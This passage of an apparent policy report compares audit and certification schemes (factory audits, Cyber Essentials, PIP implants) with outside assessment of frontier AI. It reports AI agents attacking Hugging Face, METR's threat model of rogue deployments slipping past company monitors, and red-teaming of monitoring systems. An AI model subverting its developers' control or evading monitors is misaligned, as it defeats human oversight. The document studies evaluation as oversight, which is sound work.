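Nobody knew how many violations each factory had, so some of these patterns could have innocent explanations. A returning auditor may find fewer problems because the factory fixed the earlier ones, and suppliers that pay for their own audits may be better run. But the result on payment agrees with the Gujarat trial, in which researchers compared auditors' reports with independent measurements. The result on training is also hard to dismiss, because there is no obvious reason a factory would be safer when its inspectors are less qualified.

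These differences make it risky to compare reports. Suppose one factory has ten violations and its untrained auditors notice four, while another has six and its trained auditors notice five. A brand that relies on the reports will prefer the first factory, even though it has more violations. A hospital could make the same mistake when comparing two chatbots examined by different assessors.

### Cyber Essentials

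Cyber Essentials is a British government scheme that certifies organisations for five kinds of basic protection against cyberattacks. According to DSIT, the UK's technology department, the basic level is a verified self-assessment. For Cyber Essentials Plus, the higher level, independent testers also examine a sample of the organisation's systems. Certificates last a year.

The UK government commissioned an evaluation of how the Cyber Essentials scheme was running and then a second one of its effects, Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024). When the second came out, the cybersecurity minister, Feryal Clark, said in a speech that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make a claim on their insurance and that the government could "now prove" that the scheme improved security.

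"Prove" is too strong, because organisations that volunteer for a security certificate probably also back up their data and train their staff. How much this matters depends on how often they would have claimed without the certificate. If they would have claimed at a fraction s of other organisations' rate, the certificate itself multiplied their claims by 0.08 / s:

| Claim rate of certified organisations if they had no certificate, compared with others | Reduction due to the certificate |
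|---|---|
| The same | 92% |
| Half | 84% |
| One fifth | 60% |
| 8% | None |

Selection could explain the whole difference only if these organisations were already about twelve times safer than others. Good habits alone seem unlikely to make them that much safer, so the certificate probably helps. But the two groups could also differ in size or in the insurance they buy. A small company has fewer systems for criminals to attack, and a basic policy covers fewer kinds of loss.

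The minister also said that organisations that require their suppliers to be certified have fewer security incidents through those suppliers. This could be better evidence, since the suppliers had less choice about joining, but a customer that insists on certificates may also pick its suppliers more carefully. It would be more convincing to compare how claims changed among suppliers after a large customer forced them to join with how they changed among similar companies that weren't forced.

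A voluntary scheme can also work well for its members but have little effect nationally if few organisations join. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that about 31,000 organisations held a certificate, fewer than 1% of those eligible, and that cyberattacks in Britain were at record highs. Even if certification had fully protected every holder, it could hardly have changed the national total of attacks.

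### The PIP breast implants

Hundreds of thousands of women received breast implants from the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). For years, PIP filled many of them with industrial silicone. Throughout that time, TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company separate from TÜV NORD, approved PIP's quality system as a notified body under EU law.

TÜV Rheinland first approved PIP's quality system in October 1997. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class, PIP also had to submit its implant design. According to France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (2023), PIP applied on 25 February 2004 and received its certificate 19 days later. The file named a gel from the supplier Nusil. After that, the certifier only had to visit regularly and check that PIP kept to the approved system.

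The criminal investigation found that by then PIP had been using the unapproved gel for more than a year, since October 2002. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen, in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*, describe how it avoided discovery. PIP put the industrial gel into only some implants, in no regular pattern. It kept large purchases of that gel out of its records and falsified invoices so that it seemed to be buying enough of the approved gel.

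According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017*, TÜV Rheinland's auditors made eight announced visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008. During those years they never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants.

That account came from the German courts. The French courts found that the auditors had in fact checked PIP's purchasing department. The records there showed that PIP bought none of the approved gel in 2004, though it made about 20,000 implants that year that were supposed to contain it. The Cour de cassation called this an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit.

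TÜV Rheinland argued that nobody could have seen the shortfall at a glance. It said an auditor would have had to pick out the orders for one gel among many materials, work out how much the implants needed and allow for existing stocks, and would have had no reason to do this without prior suspicion. This defence is reasonable for a year of low purchases, when a company might be using up its stock, but much less convincing for a year in which it bought no gel.

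In a second ruling on the same day, the Cour de cassation said that auditors from TÜV Rheinland's French subsidiary had also found large and recurring departures from the approved system in sterilisation and complaint handling. The auditors played these down instead of following them up, recommended that PIP keep its certificate and gradually became closer to the company.

In 2009, the French health products agency received information about possible problems. Its inspectors visited PIP on 16 and 17 March 2010 and found the wrong gel. Because they had a tip-off, their quick success does not prove that a routine visit would have found it.

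Testing the implants might have exposed the fraud much earlier. If a quarter of them contained the industrial gel, a laboratory that tested 11 at random would have had about a 96% chance of finding at least one that did. PIP could have prepared a clean batch for an announced visit, but an assessor could have avoided this by buying implants from clinics. TÜV Rheinland says in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) that its job under the rules was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test finished products.

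Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who received PIP implants in December 2008 and later had them removed, sued the certifier for €40,000. Two German courts rejected her claim before the country's highest civil court asked the Court of Justice what EU law required. The Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. But they had to stay alert, and to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not comply. The court also held that their work was meant to protect the people who use the devices, but left the conditions for claiming damages to national law.

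French courts have been more willing to hold the certifier liable. Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) reports that an appeal court awarded 13 women an average of €16,555 each. In May 2023, the Cour de cassation agreed that the certifier had missed signs it should have acted on. It still overturned parts of the earlier judgments and sent the cases to another appeal court, because one court had blamed the certifier for PIP's use of the CE mark from April 2001, before the fraud began. It also held that women outside the EU could claim, since people there trust the CE mark too. According to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, two further rulings in 2024 confirmed that the certifier could be liable for failing to make unannounced or otherwise justified inspections.

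TÜV Rheinland points out that the criminal courts recognised it as a victim of PIP's deception. The certifier could still have been careless, since part of its job is to catch manufacturers who lie. By 2018, more than 18,000 French women had had their implants removed, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin.

### Which lessons carry over to AI

The most useful lesson for AI is that assessors should check facts the applicant did not choose to show them. TRUSTe mostly took applicants' word for what they did, and TÜV Rheinland told PIP in advance when it would inspect. An AI assessor who reads only the vendor's own test results depends on the vendor in the same way. Training and payment also seem to matter, though there is stronger evidence that they lead assessors to report more faults than that they make products safer.

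It is less clear how friendly an assessor should be. In other research on thousands of factory audits, Short and colleagues found that suppliers improved more when auditors were highly trained and when monitoring was cooperative, and especially when both were true. Yet the certifier's closeness to PIP contributed to the failure in that case. AI assessors could get the benefit without the risk by having one team help the vendor fix its chatbot and a different team, with no stake in the relationship, decide whether the fix worked. Factory suppliers also improved more when they faced a greater risk of public exposure, which is a reason to publish AI assessments.

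Three differences make AI harder to certify than most of these products. The first is how often the product can change. PIP's design certificate was valid for five years, but a chatbot vendor may change its model several times in a single year. French courts were ruling on the certifier's liability 14 years after the fraud came to light, so the threat of being sued may do little to make an AI assessor careful about each model update.

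An AI system's performance also depends on who uses it and for what, whereas industrial gel is the wrong filling for an implant in any patient. Finally, a laboratory can identify a gel and regulators can measure emissions from a chimney, but AI assessors often have no agreed measure.

Researchers could still copy Edelman's method. They could use a program to send descriptions of the same few thousand emergencies to every triage chatbot on the market through ordinary customer accounts, then compare the certified chatbots with the rest. The hospital would then know whether certification is a good reason to choose a chatbot.

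## Outside assessment of the most advanced AI models

A triage chatbot may well run on a large model from another company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Outsiders assess these models too, but they usually publish a report instead of a certificate, and they look for different faults, such as a tendency to deceive developers or act without their permission. The evidence on whether this work helps comes from a handful of case reports, most of which the assessors wrote themselves.

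### Why assessors want to work inside the company

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why that is not enough. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and the model could do serious harm during that time. The risk also depends on the company's precautions, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested.

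Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, cites a 2026 case in which autonomous AI systems belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo says the problem arose so early in development that a test of the final version could not have caught it. Apollo gains work if companies accept this argument, but it is hard to dispute, because a test just before release cannot prevent something that has already happened.

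Apollo therefore wants companies to admit embedded assessors, outsiders who work inside the company with much the same access as an employee.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Anthropic pledged to give outside evaluators this kind of access, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded in September with the same pledge (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). By mid-October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced models. Anthropic supplied the team's equipment and workspace and can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026), but it cannot veto METR's reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*,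 2026).

A month later came OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with four organisations:

- Apollo will investigate whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
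- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire, which analyses what happens inside models, will help to monitor and debug training.

The terms vary a good deal. The table draws on the reports about METR's work at Anthropic, on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), on Apollo's terms as Mowshowitz quotes them, and on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

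| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Six staff with employee-like access | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training records and monitoring systems | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests |
| What the company may redact | Certain sensitive findings | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
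| Publication | The company has no veto | Two reports; anything employees said needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only the computing costs and provides devices and desks. Donations fund METR, although AI companies have given it access to their models and let it use them for free. These arrangements avoid making the assessor dependent on a client's fees.

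Goodfire's position is less clear. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work. He also cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. An assessor that hopes to sell itself to the company it assesses has a reason to please that company. But Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down, which is some evidence that it values its independence.

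OpenAI's strictest limits on assessors concern conversations with staff. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. A worried employee would find it hard to tip off the assessors privately. Such tips matter because assessors can miss what insiders know, and outside information led French inspectors to PIP's breast implants. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, also told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages.

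OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. That is a reasonable defence of a pilot, but the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee.

Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo can also publicly explain the limits of its assessment. Readers who know what the assessors could not see are much better informed than a patient who sees only a badge.

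### Testing a company's claims

In Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the organisation proposes that developers state specific safety claims and that assessors try to verify or refute them. At OpenAI it will examine four:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' control.
- Strong tests and simulated attacks do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
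- If a model reasoned about it, OpenAI could detect the reasoning.

Claims like these are easier to refute than to confirm. One proven attempt would refute the claim about internal use. But suppose staff have used a model in a million sessions, and Apollo checks 2,995 of them at random and finds no attempt. By the zero-failure rule for testing, Apollo could say with 95% confidence that attempts occur in fewer than one session in 1,000. There could still be almost 1,000 attempts in the million sessions, even if Apollo recognises every attempt it reads. Apollo would probably find more attempts by searching suspicious sessions first, but it couldn't estimate the rate from them because they wouldn't be a random sample.

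### What METR found

METR has published several assessments of AI companies and their models. The assessments differ in how much the assessors could see and how much they could tell the public.

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the argument using some non-public material and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support it. Part of that evidence was a survey about how people at Anthropic used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

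A small survey can miss a lot of disagreement. If 20 randomly chosen employees all say that a model cannot do their job, up to 14% of all staff could still think it can, at 95% confidence. The survey also measures only what employees believe, and earlier METR research found that people often misjudge how much AI helps them when they answer surveys of this kind.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It relied mostly on evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report and wrote a second review covering the changes it anticipated. The assessment therefore probably improved Anthropic's argument, but it can hardly have made the model much safer, because METR thought there was very little risk to remove.

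METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered four companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their written reasoning, and information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that run on their own without human knowledge or permission. It considered three things, much as a detective might:

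- **Means:** whether the agents were capable of harmful actions.
- **Motive:** whether they might attempt them.
- **Opportunity:** whether the attempts could get past the company's safeguards.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one very hard to stop. It expected such deployments to become considerably harder to stop within months, as the models improved. Its summary does not mention any changes the four companies made as a result.

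A narrower exercise gives more direct evidence that outsiders find faults. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal agents, and discovered several new vulnerabilities. Someone at Anthropic initiated the work. A company that asks outsiders to attack its defences probably intends to repair them, but we cannot infer from the number of vulnerabilities found how many Anthropic fixed.

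In its most consequential assessment so far, METR found that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier (AP, 2026). Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR attributed most of the continuing acceleration to AI that automates research. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report.

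In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR also disagreed publicly with Anthropic in its review on Opus 4.6. This willingness to disagree is a good sign, because it makes METR's agreement more credible.

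Cotra points out that Anthropic said in an investor filing the same week that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. METR's months of questions may have prompted that statement, or Anthropic may have had to tell investors anyway. NPR reports that the assessment led to calls for new regulation. Neither the statement nor the calls for regulation is a new safeguard.

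### How much readers have to take on trust

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers speed up. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Even with all the evidence, researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained significantly uncertain about what it meant.

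Outsiders can't check the reasoning, so how much to believe depends largely on METR's reputation. METR does not automatically object to secrecy. In an earlier review, METR (2025) saw both the full and redacted versions of an Anthropic risk report and judged the redactions justified on balance. It has also disagreed publicly with the company, which shows that it does not automatically defend it. These are decent reasons to trust METR, but readers still can't judge the evidence for themselves.

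METR has also been unusually frank that its assessment of the four companies depended on good relations with them, and that this affected its decisions. It contested relatively few redactions, sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its conclusions, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its findings, and each decision sounds sensible by itself. Together, they show that an assessor can have reasons to be gentle even if it takes no fee, because the company can refuse access next time.

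Until a company had approved the non-public information about it, it could also leave that assessment without public notice. If six companies had joined and the two with the worst results had left, the report would have covered only the other four, and readers would not have known. There is no evidence that this happened. A future agreement could prevent it by having the assessor publish the list of participants at the start.

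### Finding faults and reducing risk

These reports are fairly good evidence that capable outsiders find faults, but they do not show what share of the faults outsiders find, because nobody knows the total number.

Two teams that examine the same system separately could estimate this. Ecologists use the method to count fish: they catch some, mark them, release them and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If one team finds *a* faults, another finds *b*, and *c* of the faults appear on both lists, the estimated total is:

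N = (a × b) / c

Suppose METR finds 12 faults in a monitoring system and Apollo finds 10, with 6 in common. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6, or 20. The teams have found 16 different faults between them, so about 4 remain undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because the formula assumes every fault is equally easy to find, and both teams are likely to miss the hardest ones. OpenAI could try this with little extra effort, since it already has several assessors looking for related kinds of misbehaviour.

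It is harder to learn whether assessment reduces risk. Suppose a company's risk rises from 2 to 6 on some scale in the year after an assessment. Without the assessors, it might have risen to 8, in which case they helped a great deal, or it might have risen to 6 anyway. A fall would be just as ambiguous. Because models are improving so quickly, comparing a company with its own past reveals very little about the assessors' effect.

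There is no good group of unassessed companies to compare with, because only a few companies build the most advanced models and four of the largest took part in METR's assessment. A better comparison could be made within one company. It could choose half of its monitoring systems at random for early assessment, give the developers time to respond, and then have a different team test all the systems on the same simulated misbehaviour. If the assessed systems missed 10% of it and the others missed 20%, the difference would be a useful measure of the assessment's effect.

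Such an experiment needs tests that someone else can repeat. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, believes evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

In September, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors that include time to fix findings before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This is sensible for security holes, since an early report could help attackers. But the assessor should then publish both the original fault and the result of a retest. Readers will underestimate how much the assessment achieved if the report leaves out faults that have been fixed, and they need the retest result to know whether anyone repaired a fault.

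### New rules in the United States

In 2026, three American states passed laws about outside assessment. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* summarises them. The group supports third-party audits and advised lawmakers on the Illinois and California measures.

| State | Law | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | SB 315 | Requires developers of the most advanced models to have an independent audit every year |
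| California | SB 813 | Has a state agency convene working groups to set standards for independent verification organisations |
| California | AB 1405 | Creates a register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit |
| Virginia | HB 797 | Has a legislative commission study the licensing of auditors and recommend a law |

Illinois has gone furthest. Its law also requires developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, update it every year and publish a transparency report before they deploy a new or modified model. It sets rules for keeping and publishing audit results, too. Companies may find this law harder to avoid than employers found New York's rules on hiring tools, because the developers of the most advanced models are well known, while outsiders often can't tell whether an employer uses hiring software.

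A yearly audit may be too infrequent. If METR is right about Anthropic's pace, one year now brings roughly as much progress as two years did before. Auditors' incentives also matter more than whether the law calls them "independent". If developers choose and pay their auditors, Illinois will have roughly the system that produced false pollution readings in Gujarat and will need back-checks or something similar.

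California's register would let buyers check who is allowed to audit AI, whereas New York City keeps no such list for its hiring audits. But being listed does not make an auditor strict, and certification did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest. The register's effect will depend on the standards that the working groups write and on whether the state removes auditors who ignore them.

Virginia has only ordered a study so far. The Transparency Coalition expects its legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

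The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is a national agreement containing a set of pledges by AI companies. Anthropic, a signatory, describes a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Desai's *Fortune* article *Schellman CEO* (2026) adds that the accord asks developers to monitor risks and set up internal controls, and that an independent committee of each company's board is to oversee the findings and the response. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI presents its four agreements as part of its commitments under the accord.

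### Who counts as independent

Desai objects that the accord does not define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai gives the example of a firm that helps to design a developer's safety controls and is later hired to evaluate them, which the accord would not rule out.

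Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells accredited AI assessments, and recommends minimum qualifications for assessors and, where appropriate, accreditation. Such rules would bring Schellman business and could keep out competitors. Desai's objection is still a good one, and events since September support it. Anthropic gave METR employee-like access and OpenAI gave Transluce six weeks with selected material, yet both companies can say they work with independent evaluators.

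For now, the companies define independence themselves. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. This is a sensible test, but no embedded assessor fully passes it, because they all need the company's permission to do their work. OpenAI's protocols cover conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods. OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce employees who take part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company has good reasons to check who enters its offices, but it could also use this power to keep out a troublesome critic. One safeguard would be for the assessor to publish how many people the company rejected and why.

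The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important risks, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than it protects the public. The last is a particular danger where a certificate brings legal benefits. Some supporters of independent verification organisations would let states protect verified companies from certain lawsuits. This would encourage companies to take part but also make a lenient assessor more valuable to them. An injured person could lose the right to compensation because of a mistake by an assessor the company chose.

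Better independence rules also can't fix a poor test. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still very difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor wants to know, and that people disagree about which risks matter most.

### A clearinghouse for auditors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards and assign them to audits, so that companies no longer pick their own assessors. Companies that opted in would pay fees into the system, which is partly meant to give new auditing firms a steady income.

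Companies in the system would lose the power to choose their auditors, which plants had under Gujarat's old rules. But none of the proposal's four main recommendations is for a programme of back-checks, so an auditor with no need to please the company could still save money by doing careless work.

The other weakness is that joining would be voluntary. A developer with something to hide would have good reason to stay out or hire a more lenient assessor. A state could solve this by combining the clearinghouse with a compulsory audit like the one in Illinois, so that no developer could avoid an audit or choose its auditor.

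The federation prefers this design partly because it thinks recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and more open to partisan influence. It argues that private auditors under federal oversight could therefore do work that a neutral agency might once have done. But whoever controls the clearinghouse could also favour some auditors or threaten the accreditation of others. Assigning auditors by public random draw would make favouritism harder but would not reduce threats to accreditation.

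### Cost, secrecy and scarce skills

Desai worries that small developers will not be able to afford assessment. Apollo's work at OpenAI, which took six people four months, or two person-years, gives a rough idea of the cost. If each person costs $500,000 a year, that comes to $1 million before computing costs. OpenAI can easily afford that, but it could ruin a company with ten employees. Illinois avoids most of this problem by applying its law only to developers of the most advanced models. Other schemes could scale the assessment to the harm a product could do, as Desai also suggests.

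The need for secrecy is a more serious objection. Anthropic argues that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors or has commercial value, and every outsider with access is another person who could leak it. Assessors can lower this risk. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and only the researchers directly involved learn the details of unreleased models, which are referred to by codenames. A leak would still be harmful, so it makes sense to give deep access only to a few careful organisations.

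It makes less sense for the company alone to decide what the public may read. A company may sincerely believe that publishing evidence would help its rivals, and also be glad to keep that evidence hidden. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is better than showing them only to managers, but the committee is still part of OpenAI's structure. A regulator or a second assessor could read the unredacted report and state publicly whether the hidden evidence supports its conclusions. That would expose the secrets to only a few more people.

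The shortage of skilled assessors may be the hardest problem to solve quickly. By the same arithmetic, a yearly assessment of ten developers would need only about 20 people working full time. But they would have to understand how companies train and monitor their models, have no stake in any of those companies, and turn down the salaries the companies can offer. Desai points out that technical evaluators and professional auditors have different skills, and neither group can do the whole job. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) described AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc, and reported the argument that it should become a proper profession.

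METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. A team that sees both companies can notice what one does better than the other, but if it overlooks some kind of fault, it may do so at both.

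## What national AI verification bodies have done

The companies that build the most advanced AI models largely decide which outsiders may examine them, and skilled assessors are scarce. A government can respond by testing AI itself or by checking the firms that test it. Britain tests a few advanced models. Singapore has concentrated on everyday products and has begun to accredit the firms that test them. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) plans to put a national mark on AI systems that pass its tests.

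### Singapore's self-testing toolkit

Singapore launched AI Verify, a voluntary testing toolkit, in May 2022. According to *Singapore’s A.I.Verify builds trust through transparency*, an article on the OECD's AI website, a company downloads the software and runs it on its own computers, so its data and models stay in-house. The company can check its system against eight principles: transparency, explainability, repeatability, safety, robustness, fairness, accountability and human oversight.

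The software ran technical tests for only three of these: explainability, robustness and fairness. For the rest, the company collected evidence about its own procedures. A vendor could therefore satisfy the safety section for a triage chatbot by showing that it had assessed the risks and dealt with the ones it knew about, without counting the emergencies the chatbot missed.

Companies also set their own benchmarks, so a vendor could choose one that was easy to meet. In ISO/IEC terms, this is first-party assessment. AI Verify's makers wrote that the toolkit did not define ethical standards or guarantee that a system was safe or unbiased. It could still help an honest vendor find faults, but a hospital would learn little from knowing that a vendor had used it.

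The framework has since grown to cover 11 principles and generative AI. Singapore has also mapped it to the US NIST risk framework, so companies working in both countries can reuse some of their work. AI Verify's makers wrote in 2022 that a lasting system would also need independent testing firms, and certification bodies to approve those firms' reports. Singapore's later programmes have focused on the testing firms.

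### Testing products in use

The AI Verify Foundation runs most of these programmes. It is a nonprofit subsidiary of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government agency. In February 2025 the foundation and IMDA launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 organisations that were using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The organisations came from Singapore and eight other places and, according to TechNode Global, represented ten industries. The testing took place between March and May.

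The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* (2025) says that most work on AI safety examines the underlying model, whereas its pilot examined finished products. These included an airport's virtual assistant, a tool for summarising medical reports, a general health adviser and an assistant for investigating money laundering. The foundation favours testing the whole product because the acceptable error rate depends on the use, and because connecting a model to other data and systems creates more places for it to fail.

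A later case shows why the second reason matters. Changi General Hospital and the testing firm Guardrails AI tested a chatbot that junior doctors use to look up guidelines on diagnosis, treatment and doses. Such a chatbot has to find the right passage and then report it correctly. Suppose it finds the right passage 98% of the time and, when it does, answers correctly 97% of the time. Its overall accuracy is then:

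0.98 × 0.97 = 0.951

An assessor who gave the model the right passage and tested only its answers would report a 3% error rate. The doctors would encounter an error rate of nearly 5%, or higher if some of the guidelines were out of date.

In another case, the testing firm Vulcan examined an internal chatbot for Kasikorn Business Technology Group, the technology arm of the Thai bank Kasikornbank. Staff can write to it in Thai, in English, in a mixture of the two, or in Thai spelled with Roman letters. A test of 299 questions with no failures would rule out an overall failure rate of one in 100. But if the questions were split evenly, each way of writing would get only about 75 of them, and 75 clean answers cannot rule out a failure rate of 3.9%. To reach one in 100 for each separately, the tester would need 1,196 questions. (These figures only illustrate the problem, since the companies kept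 their actual results private.)

EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness* reports that human experts were essential at every stage of the pilot, from designing the tests to interpreting the results. This was one of the pilot's main lessons, and it is consistent with the earlier arithmetic on automatic graders.

IMDA also produced a voluntary starter kit for testing such products. The AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* lists the four risks the kit covered at that stage: made-up statements, undesirable content, disclosure of private data, and attacks through cleverly worded messages. None of these quite describes a triage chatbot that tells someone with a heart attack to see a doctor next week. A tester who followed only the kit could miss the fault that matters most to the hospital. However, the foundation does tell testers to consider the risks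 specific to each use, including risks to health.

### A sandbox with private results

The pilot led to a continuing programme, which the AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) describes. The foundation introduces a company to a testing firm and offers some guidance, and the firm runs the tests on its own computers or the company's. The programme is not a sandbox in the usual software sense of a sealed environment for running risky programs.

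The foundation and IMDA do not charge for their help, but the testing firm may charge the company. The two agencies were working on a partial subsidy for the company, with testing in Singapore as one of the conditions. Regulators may observe unless the company objects.

The company and the tester keep the results private in return for publishing an account of what the product does, which risks they considered, how they tested for them and what difficulties they had. Other testers can learn from this account, but a customer cannot find out how often the product failed.

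The secrecy gives a company in the sandbox much less reason to want a lenient tester, because nobody else will see a bad result and a good one earns no certificate. In Gujarat, by contrast, polluting factories wanted lenient auditors because a bad report could lead to closure. If a company in the sandbox is paying to learn about its product's faults, it probably wants the tester to find them, so the arrangement may be better at helping companies repair products than at helping buyers choose them.

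The sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors by May 2026, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact*. That total probably includes the pilot's 17, since the latest group contained 13 pairs of companies and testers. Some of the products, such as a chatbot that gives children and teenagers early emotional support, could do real harm if they failed. But the 30 products tested in about 15 months are a tiny share of those in use.

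### Accrediting the testers

On 18 May 2026, Singapore announced a scheme to accredit firms that test AI systems. According to EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026), it is meant to help companies find outsiders who can uncover weaknesses in a product before release. ("Jailbreaking" means getting an AI system to break its own rules.) The scheme launched on 14 October, and AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) names the first five accredited firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan.

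Before the launch, the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* set out what it would check:

- **Technical competence:** the firm can perform the particular tests it offers, judged against guidelines such as IMDA's starter kit.
- **Good standing:** the firm has a relevant track record and a commitment to doing business in Singapore.
- **Finances:** the firm is financially sustainable.
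- **Operations:** the firm has the staff and systems to do the work.
- **Business scope:** the firm's description of what it does matches what it can actually do.

Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months, after which the firm must apply again. It covers only specified kinds of testing. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, said at the launch that an accredited firm is not qualified to test every type of AI system. A hospital should therefore check that a firm's accreditation covers the tests the hospital needs.

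The scheme accredits testers and does not certify AI systems, as the foundation itself states. The foundation adds that an accredited firm's test does not cover later changes to the product or every risk that appears in use. A firm's accreditation also does not show how well the products it tested performed. A vendor could hire an accredited firm, learn that its chatbot misses one heart attack in five, and still truthfully advertise that "a Singapore-accredited firm" had tested it. A hospital considering the chatbot should therefore ask for the tester's report.

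None of the five published criteria requires independence, although ISO/IEC's definition of accreditation covers impartiality. Fion Lee-Madan of the testing firm Asenion said in May that accreditation would let firms prove that "there is independence". The foundation may look at conflicts of interest under one of the five criteria. If it doesn't, a firm could pass while depending on one client for most of its income.

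The foundation's incentives are mixed. It charges no fee, so it does not earn more by accrediting more firms. But it also wants to build up the testing industry and offers accredited firms introductions to customers, which gives it a reason not to make its requirements too strict. It also already knows several of the firms well. By my count, firms that it later accredited carried out nine of the 13 latest sandbox tests.

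 Firms that share the foundation's events and case studies may also find it easier to show a track record than an outsider would.

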